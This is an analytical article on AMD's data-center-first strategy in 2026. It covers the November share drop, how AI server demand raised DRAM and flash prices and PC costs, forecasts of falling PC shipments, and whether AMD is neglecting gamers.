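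AMD's shares fell 17.26% to $404.40 on 5 November. At 1.62 billion shares, the drop cut AMD's market value by about $137 billion, which is more than the revenue the company expects for all of 2026 and well above its implied minimum for 2027. The wider market fell too, with the Nasdaq Composite down 5.5% and the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks large chip companies, down 12%. Democrats had just won control of Congress, and according to Ehsan, news reports attributed the selloff to worries that AI would face new rules and that data center growth would slow.

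Even regulation that doesn't apply to chips could affect AMD. Rules that slowed construction permits or the use of AI could delay the data centers where customers plan to install Helios. Such delays could postpone AMD's sales, but nothing had yet changed in its orders to explain a 17% fall in its share price in one day. The shares probably fell further than the chip index because so much of AMD's value depends on growth that it has promised for 2027.

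Su responded the same day: "The market can be short-sighted, but it is what it is." The remark appeared in a Yahoo Finance clip, so it almost certainly came from the interview in which she called AMD a "data center first" company. Investors that day feared that data center spending was about to slow, which helps explain the phrase.

Su also said she did not expect demand for AI chips to slow any time soon, and that investors should think in terms of three to five years or more. In her view, more computing power makes a company smarter and better at solving problems, so it makes sense to build ahead of demand. Her critics could accept this reasoning and still worry that building ahead of demand could leave the industry with too many data centers.

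AMD's shares have swung widely since then:

| Date | Share price | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 November | $404.40 | Close |
| 12 November | $594 | High |
| 27 November | $418.68 | Close |
| 3 December | $490.43 | Close |
| 4 December | About $450 | Close, after a fall of more than 8% |

The figures for 12 and 27 November come from EconoTimes' *Advanced Micro Devices Shares Rise 3.12%, Remain Below Nov. 12 High* (2026), which also gives a November low of $370.40. Much of the movement had little to do with AMD. In mid-November, International Business Times' *Chip Stocks Bleed as Nvidia Crisis Drags Nasdaq Lower* (2026) attributed a slump in chip shares partly to turmoil in Nvidia's leadership and partly to weaker forecasts for spending on accelerators. Chip stocks then jumped when Nvidia reinstated its chief executive, but lost most of the gain a day later (Ehsan, *Chip Stocks Just Pulled a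 Whipsaw*, 2026). They fell by more than 10% in both October and November, the first time since 2008 that they had fallen that much two months in a row, according to Ehsan's *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026).

The fall on 4 December is more relevant to AMD's plans because it followed reports that OpenAI was behind its internal revenue target for the fourth quarter. OpenAI's annualized revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its own forecast, according to 每日经济新闻's *美股AI产业链，再遭抛售* (2026). OpenAI has agreed to deploy 6 gigawatts of AMD accelerators, and slower growth would make them harder to pay for. Anthropic's shares, by contrast, rose more than 4% to a record on the same day.

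AMD's share price cannot show whether OpenAI or any other customer has changed its orders. Investors were still weighing AMD's 2027 growth outlook on the morning of 4 December, according to EconoTimes' *AMD Trades at $448.31 After $42.12 Intraday Drop on Dec. 4* (2026). The fourth-quarter results will be a better test because they will show whether data center revenue reached about $12.8 billion. If revenue falls short while inventory keeps rising, delayed orders would be a likely explanation, although a shortage of one component can also leave AMD with excess stock of the others.

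## How AI data centers raise the cost of PC parts

"Data center first" could also mean that data centers get scarce parts before PCs do. On the November call, according to Kovar, Su said AMD was working with suppliers to secure wafers (the silicon discs on which factories make chips), substrates, advanced packaging and memory. Servers and PCs compete for all four to some extent. PCs lose the most in the competition for memory, and the memory makers, not AMD, decide who gets it.

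### Wafers, packaging and substrates

TSMC makes AMD's chips on several manufacturing processes, which it names in nanometers (nm). Smaller numbers mean newer processes. Two products compete directly for wafers only if they use the same process.

| Product | TSMC process for the main chips | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Venice | 2 nm | DDR5 |
| Instinct MI455X | 2 nm and 3 nm | HBM4 |
| Turin | 4 nm, or 3 nm in the versions with the most cores | DDR5 |
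| Ryzen 9000 (desktop) | 4 nm | DDR5 |
| Radeon RX 9000 | 4 nm | GDDR6 |

AMD's newest server products therefore take few wafers from its current PC chips. TSMC can convert some equipment from one process to another, but cancelling a batch of Ryzen 9000 processors would not get AMD more Venice processors, at least not quickly. The overlap in wafer supply will grow if AMD moves Ryzen to 2 nm.

Turin still made up most of EPYC sales in the third quarter, and its standard version uses the same eight-core chip as desktop Ryzen 9000 processors. AMD can therefore decide, even after TSMC has made the chips, whether to put them in Ryzens, which use one or two each, or in Turins, which use up to 16.

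Advanced packaging joins several chips so closely that they work almost as one. The MI455X depends on it because its memory must sit right beside the chips that do the arithmetic. Most Ryzen and Radeon products don't need it. The main exception is the X3D line of Ryzen processors, popular with gamers, in which AMD stacks processor cores and extra memory on top of each other.

Substrates are the small layered boards that connect a chip to the circuit board below. Server and PC chips both need them, and a large server package uses far more material than a desktop processor. Demand from data centers could also leave fewer substrates for PCs, but Su did not say that AMD's PC chips were short of them.

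### Why PCs lose out on memory

Samsung, SK hynix and Micron make most of the world's DRAM, the working memory of computers. They also make HBM, which is DRAM stacked in layers and placed beside AI accelerators. Both are made in the same factories, so a wafer used for HBM cannot be used for ordinary DRAM.

HBM also needs more wafer area than ordinary DRAM for the same amount of memory. Micron told investors in 2024 that HBM3E used about three times as much wafer supply per bit as DDR5, the current type of ordinary DRAM. It expected a higher ratio for HBM4, the next generation of HBM.

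Each MI455X carries 432 gigabytes of HBM4, so the 72 accelerators in a Helios rack have about 31,000 gigabytes in total. At a ratio of three gigabytes of ordinary DRAM to one of HBM4, the same wafers could have produced about 93,000 gigabytes of ordinary DRAM, enough for some 5,800 PCs with 16 gigabytes each.

Demand for ordinary server memory probably contributed more to the 2026 shortage than demand for HBM, the usual explanation. AI agents do much of their work on ordinary processors, which use DDR5. DRAMeXchange's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026) describes general-purpose servers with x86 processors, the family that includes EPYC, as the main memory platform for agents. 蘇 (2026) reported in *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* that cloud companies ordered more memory as server processors became easier to get. Each additional EPYC server therefore adds to demand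 for DDR5, which PCs also use.

At current and forecast prices, ordinary memory brings in roughly two to three times as much per wafer as HBM, even before counting HBM's higher assembly costs. Eastmoney's *DRAM连续10个月刷新最高价* (2026) gives an October price of about $52 for a DDR5 chip used in both PCs and servers. The chip appears to hold 16 gigabits, which makes the price $3.25 per gigabit. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reports a forecast by TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, that HBM4 will cost between $3 and $5.50 per gigabit in 2027. But the wafer area that yields one gigabit of HBM4 could yield three gigabits of DDR5, worth $9.75.

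In *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025), TrendForce predicted that DDR5 would become more profitable than HBM3E in 2026. One reason was that Nvidia had opened talks on its 2026 HBM supply in May 2025, when buyers still had more bargaining power than suppliers, according to I-Connect007's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026*. Moving wafers back from HBM to DDR5 would ease the shortage, but PC makers would still have to outbid cloud companies for the extra memory.

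PC makers are in a weak position to do that. In the second quarter of 2026, memory makers reduced shipments to them even though demand for PC memory had weakened, according to EMSNow's *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26*. PC makers that received less than they wanted had to buy the rest at higher prices. By the fourth quarter they were buying aggressively because they expected even less memory in 2027, as 蘇 notes. This stockpiling helps explain why PC memory kept rising in price while PC sales were weak.

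Cloud companies pay the high prices too. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimated in August that DRAM and flash storage would take up 47% of large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. Total spending would rise 50% in 2027, but spending on everything else would fall by about 9%. The 68% may be too high, because TrendForce has since lowered its forecasts for memory sales. Still, a fall in non-memory spending would also hurt AMD's data center business, unless the memory inside its accelerators accounts for much of the increase in memory spending.

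### How far prices have risen

Large buyers and memory makers negotiate contract prices every month or quarter. In the fourth quarter of 2025, these prices rose much faster than TrendForce had expected. It first forecast that ordinary DRAM would rise 8–13%, then raised that to 18–23% in October. By late November its forecast was 45–50%, according to SemiMedia's *DRAM prices set to climb in Q4 as HBM demand tightens supply* (2025).

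The steepest rise came in early 2026. TrendForce's *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded* (2026) forecast that PC memory prices would at least double in a single quarter. The table gives TrendForce's forecasts for 2026 as changes from the previous quarter. NAND flash is the storage chip used in solid-state drives (SSDs).

| Quarter of 2026 | Ordinary DRAM | NAND flash |
|---|---|---|
| First | +90–95% | +55–60% |
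| Second | +58–63% | +70–75% |
| Third | +13–18% | +10–15% |
| Fourth | +10–15% | +8–13% |

권 (2026) reported in *내년 메모리 시장 엇갈린 전망…낸드값 하락·D램 공급 부족* that TrendForce cut the last figure for flash, previously 15–20%, in November. Multiplied together, the forecasts imply that ordinary DRAM cost 3.7 to 4.3 times as much in the fourth quarter of 2026 as a year earlier, and flash 3.1 to 3.6 times as much.

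Sales figures suggest that the forecasts were close. Counterpoint, another research firm, found that DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369% higher than a year earlier, while shipments grew only about 4%, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. The average price must therefore have risen to about 4.5 times its earlier level.

TrendForce expected graphics memory prices to rise in each quarter from the second to the fourth, but gave no percentages. Radeon RX 9000 cards use GDDR6, an older type that suppliers are gradually phasing out. The newer GDDR7 is scarce because memory makers favor server DRAM on their advanced production lines. According to 蘇, some PC brands are considering GDDR6 again to save money. That would be a problem for Radeon, because more buyers would compete for memory that fewer suppliers want to make.

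Price rises slowed towards the end of the year. A common chip of DDR4, the memory generation before DDR5, cost $27.50 in October, up from $26 in September, according to Eastmoney's *10月DRAM价格再创新高* (2026). In the latest month, PC memory prices rose for the eighth month in a row to another record, but weak PC demand limited the increase, according to Edaily's *낸드값 23개월 만에 꺾였다…D램 상승폭도 둔화* (2026). Flash for memory cards and USB sticks became cheaper for the first time in 23 months.

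### What this adds to the price of a PC

A mid-range PC that cost $900 at the end of 2025 might have 16 gigabytes of DDR5 and a 1-terabyte SSD. The memory consists of eight 16-gigabit chips, which cost $416 at October's contract price of $52 each. That price had more than doubled since the end of 2025, when the same chips cost less than $208.

The SSD needs about sixteen 512-gigabit flash chips. According to 권, each chip cost $13.79 in late November on the spot market, where buyers pay for immediate delivery, so sixteen cost about $221. Working backwards through TrendForce's forecasts gives roughly $65 for the same sixteen at the end of 2025. The 2025 figure is rougher because it comes from applying contract price changes to a spot price.

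| Part | End of 2025 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 GB of DDR5 | $208 | $416 |
| Flash for a 1 TB SSD | $65 | $221 |
| Everything else | $627 | $627 |
| Whole PC | $900 | $1,264 |

The PC would cost 40% more, although nothing else in it, including the processor, had changed. Memory alone would add 23%. The increase would be larger if the PC maker and the shop kept their usual percentage margins.

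Manufacturers can hide some of the increase by lowering a machine's specifications. Halving the SSD capacity would save about $110 and lower the price to about $1,154. Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) reports that PC brands are reducing SSD capacity in mainstream models. Cheaper stock from earlier in the year also delays the effect, but 蘇 expected laptops built with the more expensive parts to reach shops in the fourth quarter.

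People who build their own PCs may not be paying the full increase yet either. A 32-gigabyte DDR5 kit cost about $675 in the United States in late November, according to Pritchard (2026), in *RAM Prices in 2027*. But its 16 chips would cost $832 at October's contract price. Sellers probably still have memory they bought for less. In early November, only one kit of this size was still selling for under ¥60,000 in Tokyo's Akihabara electronics district, according to 佐藤 (2026), in *DDR5-6000 64GB×2枚組はさらに値上がりし55万円に、16GB×2枚組は6万円を切るモデルが1件のみに減少 [11月前半のメモリ価格]*.

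### When prices might come down

Storage will probably get cheaper before memory does. According to 권, TrendForce expects contract prices for flash to fall by up to 5% in the first quarter of 2027, and prices for all types of flash to be falling from the second quarter. Chinese cloud companies have cut their SSD orders because they can't get enough accelerators, have too much inventory and are slow to make money from AI. The industry's flash output should also grow by 25–30% in 2027.

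Chinese companies have also ordered less server DRAM, but North American cloud companies quickly took the supply they gave up. TrendForce still expects DRAM prices to rise by 5–10% in the first quarter of 2027, 3–8% in the second and 0–5% in each of the last two, according to EconoTimes. Prices at the end of 2027 would then be 8–31% higher than a year earlier. Morales (2026) reports in *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim* that TrendForce doesn't expect prices to fall until 2028. They would have to drop by at least 75% to return to their late 2025 level.

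The memory makers expect the shortage to last longer. Samsung forecasts a shortage through 2028, and SK hynix says its output is practically sold out until 2029, although that includes orders still under negotiation. Both companies benefit if buyers believe them, because worried customers sign long contracts at high prices. Their forecasts are therefore weaker evidence than TrendForce's, but SK hynix has already committed more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity under such contracts.

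New factories may not help PC buyers much at first. TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2026) reported in July that Samsung, SK hynix and Micron were all opening new ones. But according to Eastmoney, Korean manufacturers are expected to make at least 20% less PC memory in 2027 than in 2026 because they are expanding server memory production instead.

Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, cites a more alarming forecast from industry sources that supply from the leading manufacturers will fall 30–50% over two to three quarters. Given the new factories, this more plausibly refers to the supply left for buyers without long contracts than to total output.

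### Is AMD moving parts from PCs to servers?

There is strong evidence that AI data centers make PC parts more expensive. The separate claim that AMD itself takes parts away from PC products is much harder to support. A PC with an Intel processor needs the same memory as one with a Ryzen, so its buyer faces the same increase in memory prices whatever AMD does.

AMD's own purchases can't explain much of the memory shortage. At a gross margin of 56%, the products it sold in the third quarter cost about $5.9 billion to make. Even if AMD had spent all of that on DRAM, the total would have been only 3% of the $192 billion DRAM makers took in, according to Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). Including parts for AMD's growing inventory might raise this ceiling to about 5%. AMD also adds to demand indirectly, because its customers buy memory for their EPYC servers,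 but the same is true of every other company that sells server chips.

Su's statement that demand is higher than supply was almost certainly about data centers rather than PC chips. According to Kovar, an analyst had asked whether demand would still exceed supply if AMD could get more components, and Su responded by talking about growth in the server and data center business. The summary in 东方财富网 links the shortage to wafers, substrates, HBM and advanced packaging. No Ryzen processor uses HBM, and few need advanced packaging.

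Su described the opposite problem in PCs. Sales to the final buyers ("sell-through") slowed late in the quarter because memory and other components cost more. AMD was therefore limiting what it shipped to PC makers and distributors ("sell-in") to keep unsold chips from piling up. It would have had little reason to worry about unsold chips if it had been withholding Ryzen chips from the PC market. Client revenue also grew, mainly on strong sales of laptop processors. This is AMD's own account, but it fits the wider evidence that memory is what PC makers lack.

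AMD has a motive to favor servers, which are much more profitable for it than PC and gaming products, and it can easily shift supply to them because Turin and desktop Ryzen share a chip. Su said AMD had secured more supply for EPYC and Instinct since August, but that doesn't mean it took parts away from PCs, and she mentioned no shortage of Ryzen chips when discussing the PC business. A shortage might appear later if PC demand recovers while server demand stays high.

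Graphics cards are the clearest case of AMD selling potential gaming hardware to AI users. The Radeon AI PRO R9700, a card for running AI models on a workstation, uses the same graphics chip as the Radeon RX 9070 XT gaming card but has 32 gigabytes of memory instead of 16, enough for two of the gaming cards. Radeon AI PRO revenue grew significantly from the second quarter to the third, according to 东方财富网. AMD does not say how many it sold, and retail sales of Radeon graphics cards grew over the same period, so it is not clear that AI buyers left fewer cards for gamers.

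## The forecast that PC shipments will fall in 2027

Su expected a bad year for PCs, again because memory was expensive. According to Kovar, she said on the 3 November call that AMD was "planning for PC market unit shipments to decline by a double-digit percentage" in 2027. When an analyst later asked about the client business, she called this a "planning assumption". *AMD plans for a weaker PC market in 2027 as embedded growth* (Hsiao, 2026) described AMD as preparing for "another difficult year in PCs".

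### What the forecast covers

The forecast covers the number of PCs that all manufacturers ship, including those with Intel and Apple processors, not how much buyers will spend on them.

A "double-digit" fall means 10% or more. IDC, a research firm that counts PC shipments, expects 255 million PCs to ship in 2026, according to *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 2026). A 10% fall from there would leave about 230 million in 2027, and a 20% fall about 204 million.

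AMD has to order wafers months before it sells the chips made from them, so it has to plan around some estimate of the PC market even if nobody can predict it well. If the estimate is too high, AMD ends up with chips it can't sell, and if it is too low, AMD loses some sales. A company that worries more about unsold chips than lost sales might plan for a worse year than it expects.

Shipments can also fall while revenue rises. Gangwar reports that IDC forecasts an 11.2% fall in shipments and a 15.7% rise in prices for the whole PC market in 2027. If a shop that sold 1,000 PCs at $900 each saw the same changes, it would sell 888 PCs at about $1,041 each the next year, and its revenue would rise 2.7%, from $900,000 to about $924,000.

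In February, IDC (2026) made a similar forecast for 2026, expecting shipments to fall 11.3% while revenue rose 1.6%. A month later, Ubrani and Reith (2026), two IDC analysts, put that revenue at $274 billion.

AMD would receive little of the extra money. In the earlier example of a PC whose price rose from $900 to $1,264, memory and flash accounted for the entire increase. If PC makers sell 11% fewer machines, and the mix and prices of processors stay the same, processor makers' revenue from PCs falls 11%, even if buyers spend more on PCs overall.

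### Why AMD is limiting its shipments

Su linked the slowdown in sell-through to consumers, whom she expected to be especially sensitive to higher prices. A household can keep an old laptop for another year. Companies usually replace laptops on a schedule, and a laptop costs them little compared with the salary of the employee using it. Su also expected the second half of 2026 to be weaker than usual. PC shipments normally rise in those months because of the new school year and the holidays.

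AMD is limiting sell-in because shipping more processors than PC makers use would only postpone the fall in its sales and make it steeper. Suppose PC makers use 10 million AMD processors per quarter, and demand drops to 8 million. If AMD cuts its shipments to 8 million immediately, its sales fall 20% and stay there. If it keeps shipping 10 million for another two quarters, PC makers and distributors end up with 4 million spare processors. To use those up in one quarter, they would order only 4 million more, and AMD's sales would fall 60%.

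The spare processors also lose value while they are unsold. Distributors cut prices to get rid of them, which makes it harder to sell new models at full price.

### The downturn of 2022 and 2023

AMD last faced a similar PC downturn in 2022 and 2023. Households, schools and companies had bought huge numbers of PCs during the pandemic, so by 2022 most people who needed a new PC had one. Inflation also left buyers with less to spend. Worldwide shipments fell by about 16% in 2022 and another 14% in 2023, a total drop of about 28%.

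PC makers had built up stocks during the chip shortage of 2021, and they cut their orders sharply when demand fell. AMD had forecast revenue of about $6.7 billion for the third quarter of 2022 but took in only $5.6 billion, mainly because of weak PC sales. In the first quarter of 2023, PC shipments fell about 29% from a year earlier, but AMD's client revenue fell 65%, to $739 million, and the client business lost money. AMD was shipping fewer processors than PC makers were using so that the PC makers could use up their stocks.

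That experience explains Su's caution in 2026, but the two downturns have different causes. In 2022, demand fell first, and memory then became very cheap, so PC makers and shops could attract buyers with discounts. In 2026, high memory prices are putting buyers off. If AMD cut the price of a $200 processor by a quarter, the buyer of the mid-range PC would save $50 against an increase of $364.

### Shipment figures and other forecasts

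PC shipments were already falling quickly when Su spoke. The table's first-quarter figure comes from Gartner (2026), and the fourth-quarter forecast from Kang (2026), in *Global PC Shipments Plunge 21% in Q3 2026*, for Counterpoint. The rest are IDC's. Its *PC Market Woes Continue* (2026) covers the second and third quarters, Gangwar gives the forecasts for 2026 and 2027, and TechSpot's *PC shipments are headed for their lowest level since 2005* (2026) reports the one for 2028.

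| Period | PCs shipped | Change on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2026 | 62.8 million | +4% |
| Q2 2026 | about 69 million | −3.8% |
| Q3 2026 | 62.7 million | −20.1% |
| Q4 2026 (forecast) | not given | −27% |
| 2026 (forecast) | 255 million | −13.9% |
| 2027 (forecast) | 227 million | −11.2% |
| 2028 (forecast) | about 236 million | +4.0% |

Other trackers' figures for the third quarter of 2026 are close to IDC's. Counterpoint found a fall of 21% and Omdia 21.2%, according to 新浪科技's *IDC&Omdia：2026年Q3全球PC出货量同比下降20.1%至21.2%* (2026). IDC counted 78.5 million PCs in the same quarter of 2025 (Silva, *IDC report shows worldwide PC shipments dropped 20.1% in Q3 2026*, 2026), so the market shrank by almost 16 million machines. It was the worst third-quarter fall IDC has recorded, and Lenovo, Dell and HP, the three largest PC makers, each shipped over 20% fewer PCs, according to Slashdot's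 *Q3 2026 Was Historically Bad For PC Shipments* (2026). The falls at the end of 2022 and the start of 2023 were larger, at 28–29%.

The third-quarter figure probably exaggerates the fall in purchases. These trackers count PCs when manufacturers ship them, and manufacturers and shops had stocked up early in the year to get ahead of price rises. Gartner called the first quarter's growth "artificially inflated" for this reason. By the third quarter, shops were selling what they already had. The fourth-quarter comparison has a similar problem, because shipments were unusually high a year earlier. Gartner (2026) reported that they rose 9.3%, to 71.5 million, in the last quarter of 2025, as people replaced PCs to get Windows 11 and companies built up stocks before memory prices rose.

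Even so, AMD's assumption could come true without PC sales continuing to worsen through 2027. A 27% fall from Gartner's 71.5 million would leave about 52 million PCs in the fourth quarter of 2026, and four quarters at that level would total 209 million. Gartner counted just over 270 million in 2025, so the 13.9% fall IDC expects would put 2026 at about 232 million. Shipments in 2027 would then be 10% lower than in 2026, even though they had stayed flat all year. This check is rough, since it combines three firms' figures and ignores the seasons, but it makes a double-digit fall look like a fairly ordinary assumption.

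IDC's forecast of an 11.2% fall came out a month after AMD's call. If AMD is planning for a fall of about that size, it isn't being especially cautious. But Su gave no upper limit, so AMD may be preparing for a considerably larger one.

IDC's changing forecasts are a reason not to trust the exact number. In February it expected the PC market to be flat in 2027, and ten months later it expected the lowest annual total since 2005. It had also lowered its 2026 forecast from a fall of 11.3% to a fall of 13.9%. In October, IDC warned that a weakening economy could make the next few quarters worse.

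IDC expects annual PC shipments to fall by 69 million between 2025 and 2027. The 4% growth expected in 2028 would bring back only about 9 million of those. IDC expects memory supply to improve only in the second half of 2028.

PC buyers may briefly find lower prices before then. IDC thought shops with too much stock might run promotions, and by December it was advising people to buy during the holidays, when some laptops with 16 gigabytes of memory cost less than $500.

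### Can AMD outperform the market?

Su told analysts that AMD expected to outperform the PC market in 2027. This is a weaker promise than the one she made early in 2026, because a company can outperform a shrinking market while its own sales shrink. She expected the market to be "down a bit" then, but TechRadar quoted her as saying that "we believe we can grow our PC business". *AMD doubles data center revenue year over year, but gaming revenue plunged* (Roach, 2026) reports that she was still "optimistic" about the client market in August.

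How much weaker the promise is depends on whether Su was measuring the market in units or revenue. If she meant units, AMD could ship 9% fewer processors and still beat IDC's forecast. If she meant revenue, AMD would have to grow faster than the almost 3% that IDC's figures imply for the market. Her forecast was about units, so she more likely meant units, which is the easier target.

AMD did outperform the PC market in the third quarter. Its client revenue rose 7% while worldwide PC shipments fell by a fifth, although comparing revenue with units slightly overstates AMD's advantage. AMD also did better than the market between the second and third quarters, when its client revenue fell by about 4% and PC shipments fell 9.1%. The 4% figure is calculated from the Client and Gaming segment, which shrank 3% between the two quarters, according to Blackwood. Gaming revenue had fallen 31% in the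 second quarter, to just under $0.8 billion, and was about the same in the third, so the segment's decline must have come from client revenue.

Much of AMD's advantage has come from taking customers from Intel. TechSpot reports that AMD now ships more than 30% of x86 PC processors, the type that both companies make, up from about a quarter in 2025. Its share of all PCs is lower because Apple and some Windows laptops use Arm processors. If the x86 market shrank by a fifth while AMD's share rose from 25% to 30%, AMD would have shipped about 4% fewer processors. To increase its revenue by 7%, it would have needed to earn about 11% more from each one.

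The next table shows how many processors AMD would ship in 2027 compared with 2026, assuming a 30% share in 2026 and an x86 market that shrinks as fast as the overall PC market.

| AMD's share in 2027 | If the market falls 11.2% | If the market falls 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | −11% | −20% |
| 32% | −5% | −15% |
| 34% | +1% | −9% |
| 36% | +7% | −4% |

AMD would outperform the market in every row of the table but the first. If IDC's forecast is right, AMD would need to gain about four percentage points of market share to keep its shipments level, which seems possible after a gain of about five.

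AMD hopes to sell more business PCs and more expensive consumer models. According to 东方财富网, Su said that business PCs were becoming a larger part of AMD's client revenue. Eight of the ten largest banks now use PCs with Ryzen PRO, AMD's line for businesses, as do seven of the ten largest health care and car companies. These figures don't measure how widely each company uses the PCs, since a bank that bought a few hundred laptops for one department would count. AMD may therefore have plenty of room to sell more to companies that have already tested its products.

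More expensive PCs are a sensible target because memory is usually a smaller part of their price. An extra $364 adds 40% to the price of a $900 PC but only 18% to that of a $2,000 PC with the same memory and storage. TechSpot reports that IDC also expects PC makers to concentrate on expensive models and drop many of the cheapest, while 新浪科技 notes that standard memory is falling from 16 gigabytes back to 8. If cheap PCs account for most of the lost shipments, a company that sells mainly expensive ones will outperform the market almost automatically.

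There are several reasons to doubt that AMD can keep this up:

- AMD's client growth has already slowed a great deal. It was 46% in the third quarter of 2025, according to Constellation Research's *AMD's data center, PC units shine in Q3* (2025), compared with 7% a year later.
- Many companies replaced their PCs in 2025 because Microsoft was ending support for Windows 10. They won't need to replace them again for several years, and in a weak economy they can wait longer.
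- Intel helped AMD by running short of chips. In late 2025, Intel told investors it was giving server processors priority over cheap PC processors in its factories. It could win back customers once it has more capacity, and because it owns factories that cost money even when idle, it has a strong reason to cut prices in a shrinking market.

The most expensive PCs can also be the most exposed to memory prices. HP and Lenovo have launched business laptops and small desktops with AMD's Ryzen AI Max PRO 400 processors, which can run AI models with up to 300 billion parameters locally. Even compressed to four bits per parameter, a model of that size takes up 150 gigabytes of memory, which would cost about $3,900 at October's price for DDR5 chips. Some companies will pay this to keep their data off other companies' servers, but probably too few to make up for lost sales of millions of ordinary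 laptops.

AMD's chief technology officer, Mark Papermaster, was also gloomier than Su about the upper end of the PC market. GamesRadar+'s *AMD chief suggests it's good fewer people can afford RAM* quotes him telling a UBS conference that the market would decline "across really the entire set of SKUs", meaning expensive products as well as cheap ones. He added that the decline was "going to free up more memory for server". AMD would sell fewer Ryzen processors in such a market, but memory that PC makers didn't buy could go into servers with EPYC processors, which are more profitable for AMD.

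## Is AMD abandoning gamers?

AMD gives gamers a lower priority than data centers, and by late 2026 this had started to affect which products they could buy and when. But it was still releasing gaming products and designing chips for future consoles, which a company that was leaving the business would have little reason to do. The charge of abandonment combines four claims, and the evidence for some is much better than for others:

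- AMD ranks data centers above gaming.
- AMD's gaming business is shrinking because of that ranking.
- Gamers will get fewer products, or get them later or at higher prices.
- Gamers have no better company to turn to.

### How gamers and the press reacted

On 6 November, TechRadar's *AMD CEO enrages gamers by saying it's now a 'data center first'* reported that gamers were unhappy with what they saw as abandonment, and called Su's remark "a telling admission". Their disappointment makes more sense given that they had already soured on Nvidia for favoring data center chips, as Giannotti (2026) pointed out in *AMD lembra gamers que está do lado deles após falas contraditórias*. Nerces was less surprised, and wrote that AMD had only made official what everyone had already noticed.

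It is unclear how many gamers were angry. The coverage relied on a small number of online comments, although "enrages gamers" suggests a large group, and people who don't care about a chief executive's interview rarely post about it. None of the articles included a survey, or sales figures showing that people had stopped buying Radeon cards.

AMD's attempts to win gamers back prolonged the coverage. TechSpot reported that AMD posted its beach picture with the text "Never forget who was there for you at your lowest". TechSpot's writer suspected that AMD was trying to benefit from the turmoil at Nvidia, whose chief executive had just resigned, and concluded that AMD wanted to be "another AI company that happens to make gaming GPUs".

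After Su appeared at a new Micro Center computer store in Austin, AMD's Japanese account posted that AMD loves gamers (Fowler (2026), in *AMD Japan Says “AMD Loves Gamers,” and X’s Community Notes Brought Receipts*). The account claimed that AMD valued its interactions with gamers "above all else" (Haslam (2026), in *AMD’s Twitter brag that it ‘loves gamers’ met with savage Community Note*). X users responded with a Community Note, a correction that appears under a post, and cited Su's own words about data centers.

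X shows such a note only if contributors who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful, so the note is better evidence of a widely shared view than one angry comment. But the contributors only had to agree that the correction was useful, not that AMD had betrayed anyone.

The argument resumed in December after Mark Papermaster's remark about freeing up memory for servers. TechPowerUp's *AMD CTO Calls Weaker PC Demand Good News for Server Memory Supply* said AMD seemed to be having "a bit of an identity crisis". PC Format's *CTO AMD twierdzi, że malejąca liczba zakupów komputerów osobistych „uwolni więcej pamięci* (2026) concluded that the shrinking consumer market bothered AMD's leaders less and less.

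Papermaster told the same audience that AMD remained firmly committed to PCs, according to IT之家's *AMD预测2027年消费者业务下滑，正好优先保障服务器内存供应* (2026). The Chinese news site added that AMD had never said it would give up consumer processors. The headlines about the talk left this out. Still, up to early December AMD answered its critics mostly with reassurance, which told gamers less than a price or a release date would have.

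### What would count as abandonment

The memory maker Micron, for example, announced in December 2025 that it would close Crucial, its consumer brand of memory and SSDs, so it could supply larger customers in faster-growing markets. It planned to stop shipping Crucial products to shops within about three months.

AMD could also abandon gamers without announcing it, by not replacing its gaming products as they age. The table distinguishes this from giving gaming a lower priority.

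| Area | Lower priority | Abandonment |
|---|---|---|
| Radeon cards | Fewer models, no top-end card, longer waits between generations | No successor to the RX 9000 series |
| Ryzen processors | New designs reach servers first | No new processors for gaming PCs |
| Consoles | AMD turns down smaller projects | AMD stops designing console chips |
| Software | New features only for the newest cards | No driver updates for cards still on sale |
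| Supply | Servers come first in a shortage | AMD stops supplying shops and PC makers |

Gamers have a legitimate complaint if gaming's lower priority at AMD makes them wait an extra year for a graphics card or pay $200 more for it. But AMD can make up for a late product with the next one, whereas rebuilding a disbanded design team would take years.

Designing a new generation of graphics chips also takes several years, so AMD could keep releasing products for some time after deciding to stop developing them. Its work on future products is therefore better evidence of its intentions than its recent launches.

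### Does AMD rank data centers above gaming?

AMD clearly puts data centers ahead of gamers, although the November interview is not the best evidence for this. The interview shows that Su thinks of AMD as a data center company first, but her sentence was about the company's profile and gave no figures for how AMD divides its engineers, chips or research money.

In 2024, *AMD is turning its back on flagship gaming GPUs* reported that AMD was prioritizing AI chips over its most powerful gaming cards. Jack Huynh, who runs AMD's PC and graphics business, said AMD aimed to gain market share at lower prices instead of competing for the title of "King of the Hill".

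AMD followed through on this. The top card in its RX 7000 series launched in 2022 at a list price of $999, while the top card in the RX 9000 series launched in 2025 at $599. Gamers who wanted something faster had to buy from Nvidia.

AMD also had a sensible gaming reason to drop its flagship card. Game developers put more work into supporting hardware that many of their players own, so a company with a small market share may gain more from selling a lot of mid-range cards than a few very expensive ones. The decision shows that AMD put AI ahead of gaming, but a company trying to recover in gaming might make the same choice.

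Papermaster was more direct. IT之家 reports that he called the supply chains of AMD's PC and data center businesses flexible, so AMD could direct some of the memory freed by falling PC sales to servers. *AMD CTO says high RAM prices ‘will free up more memory’* (Roach, 2026) reports that he also expected AMD's own client revenue to decline over the next year.

That applies the ranking to actual parts. But Papermaster was describing parts that would go unused in PCs because high prices had put buyers off. AMD would be treating gamers considerably worse if it took parts from PC products that were selling well, and he did not say it was doing that.

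### Why gaming revenue fell

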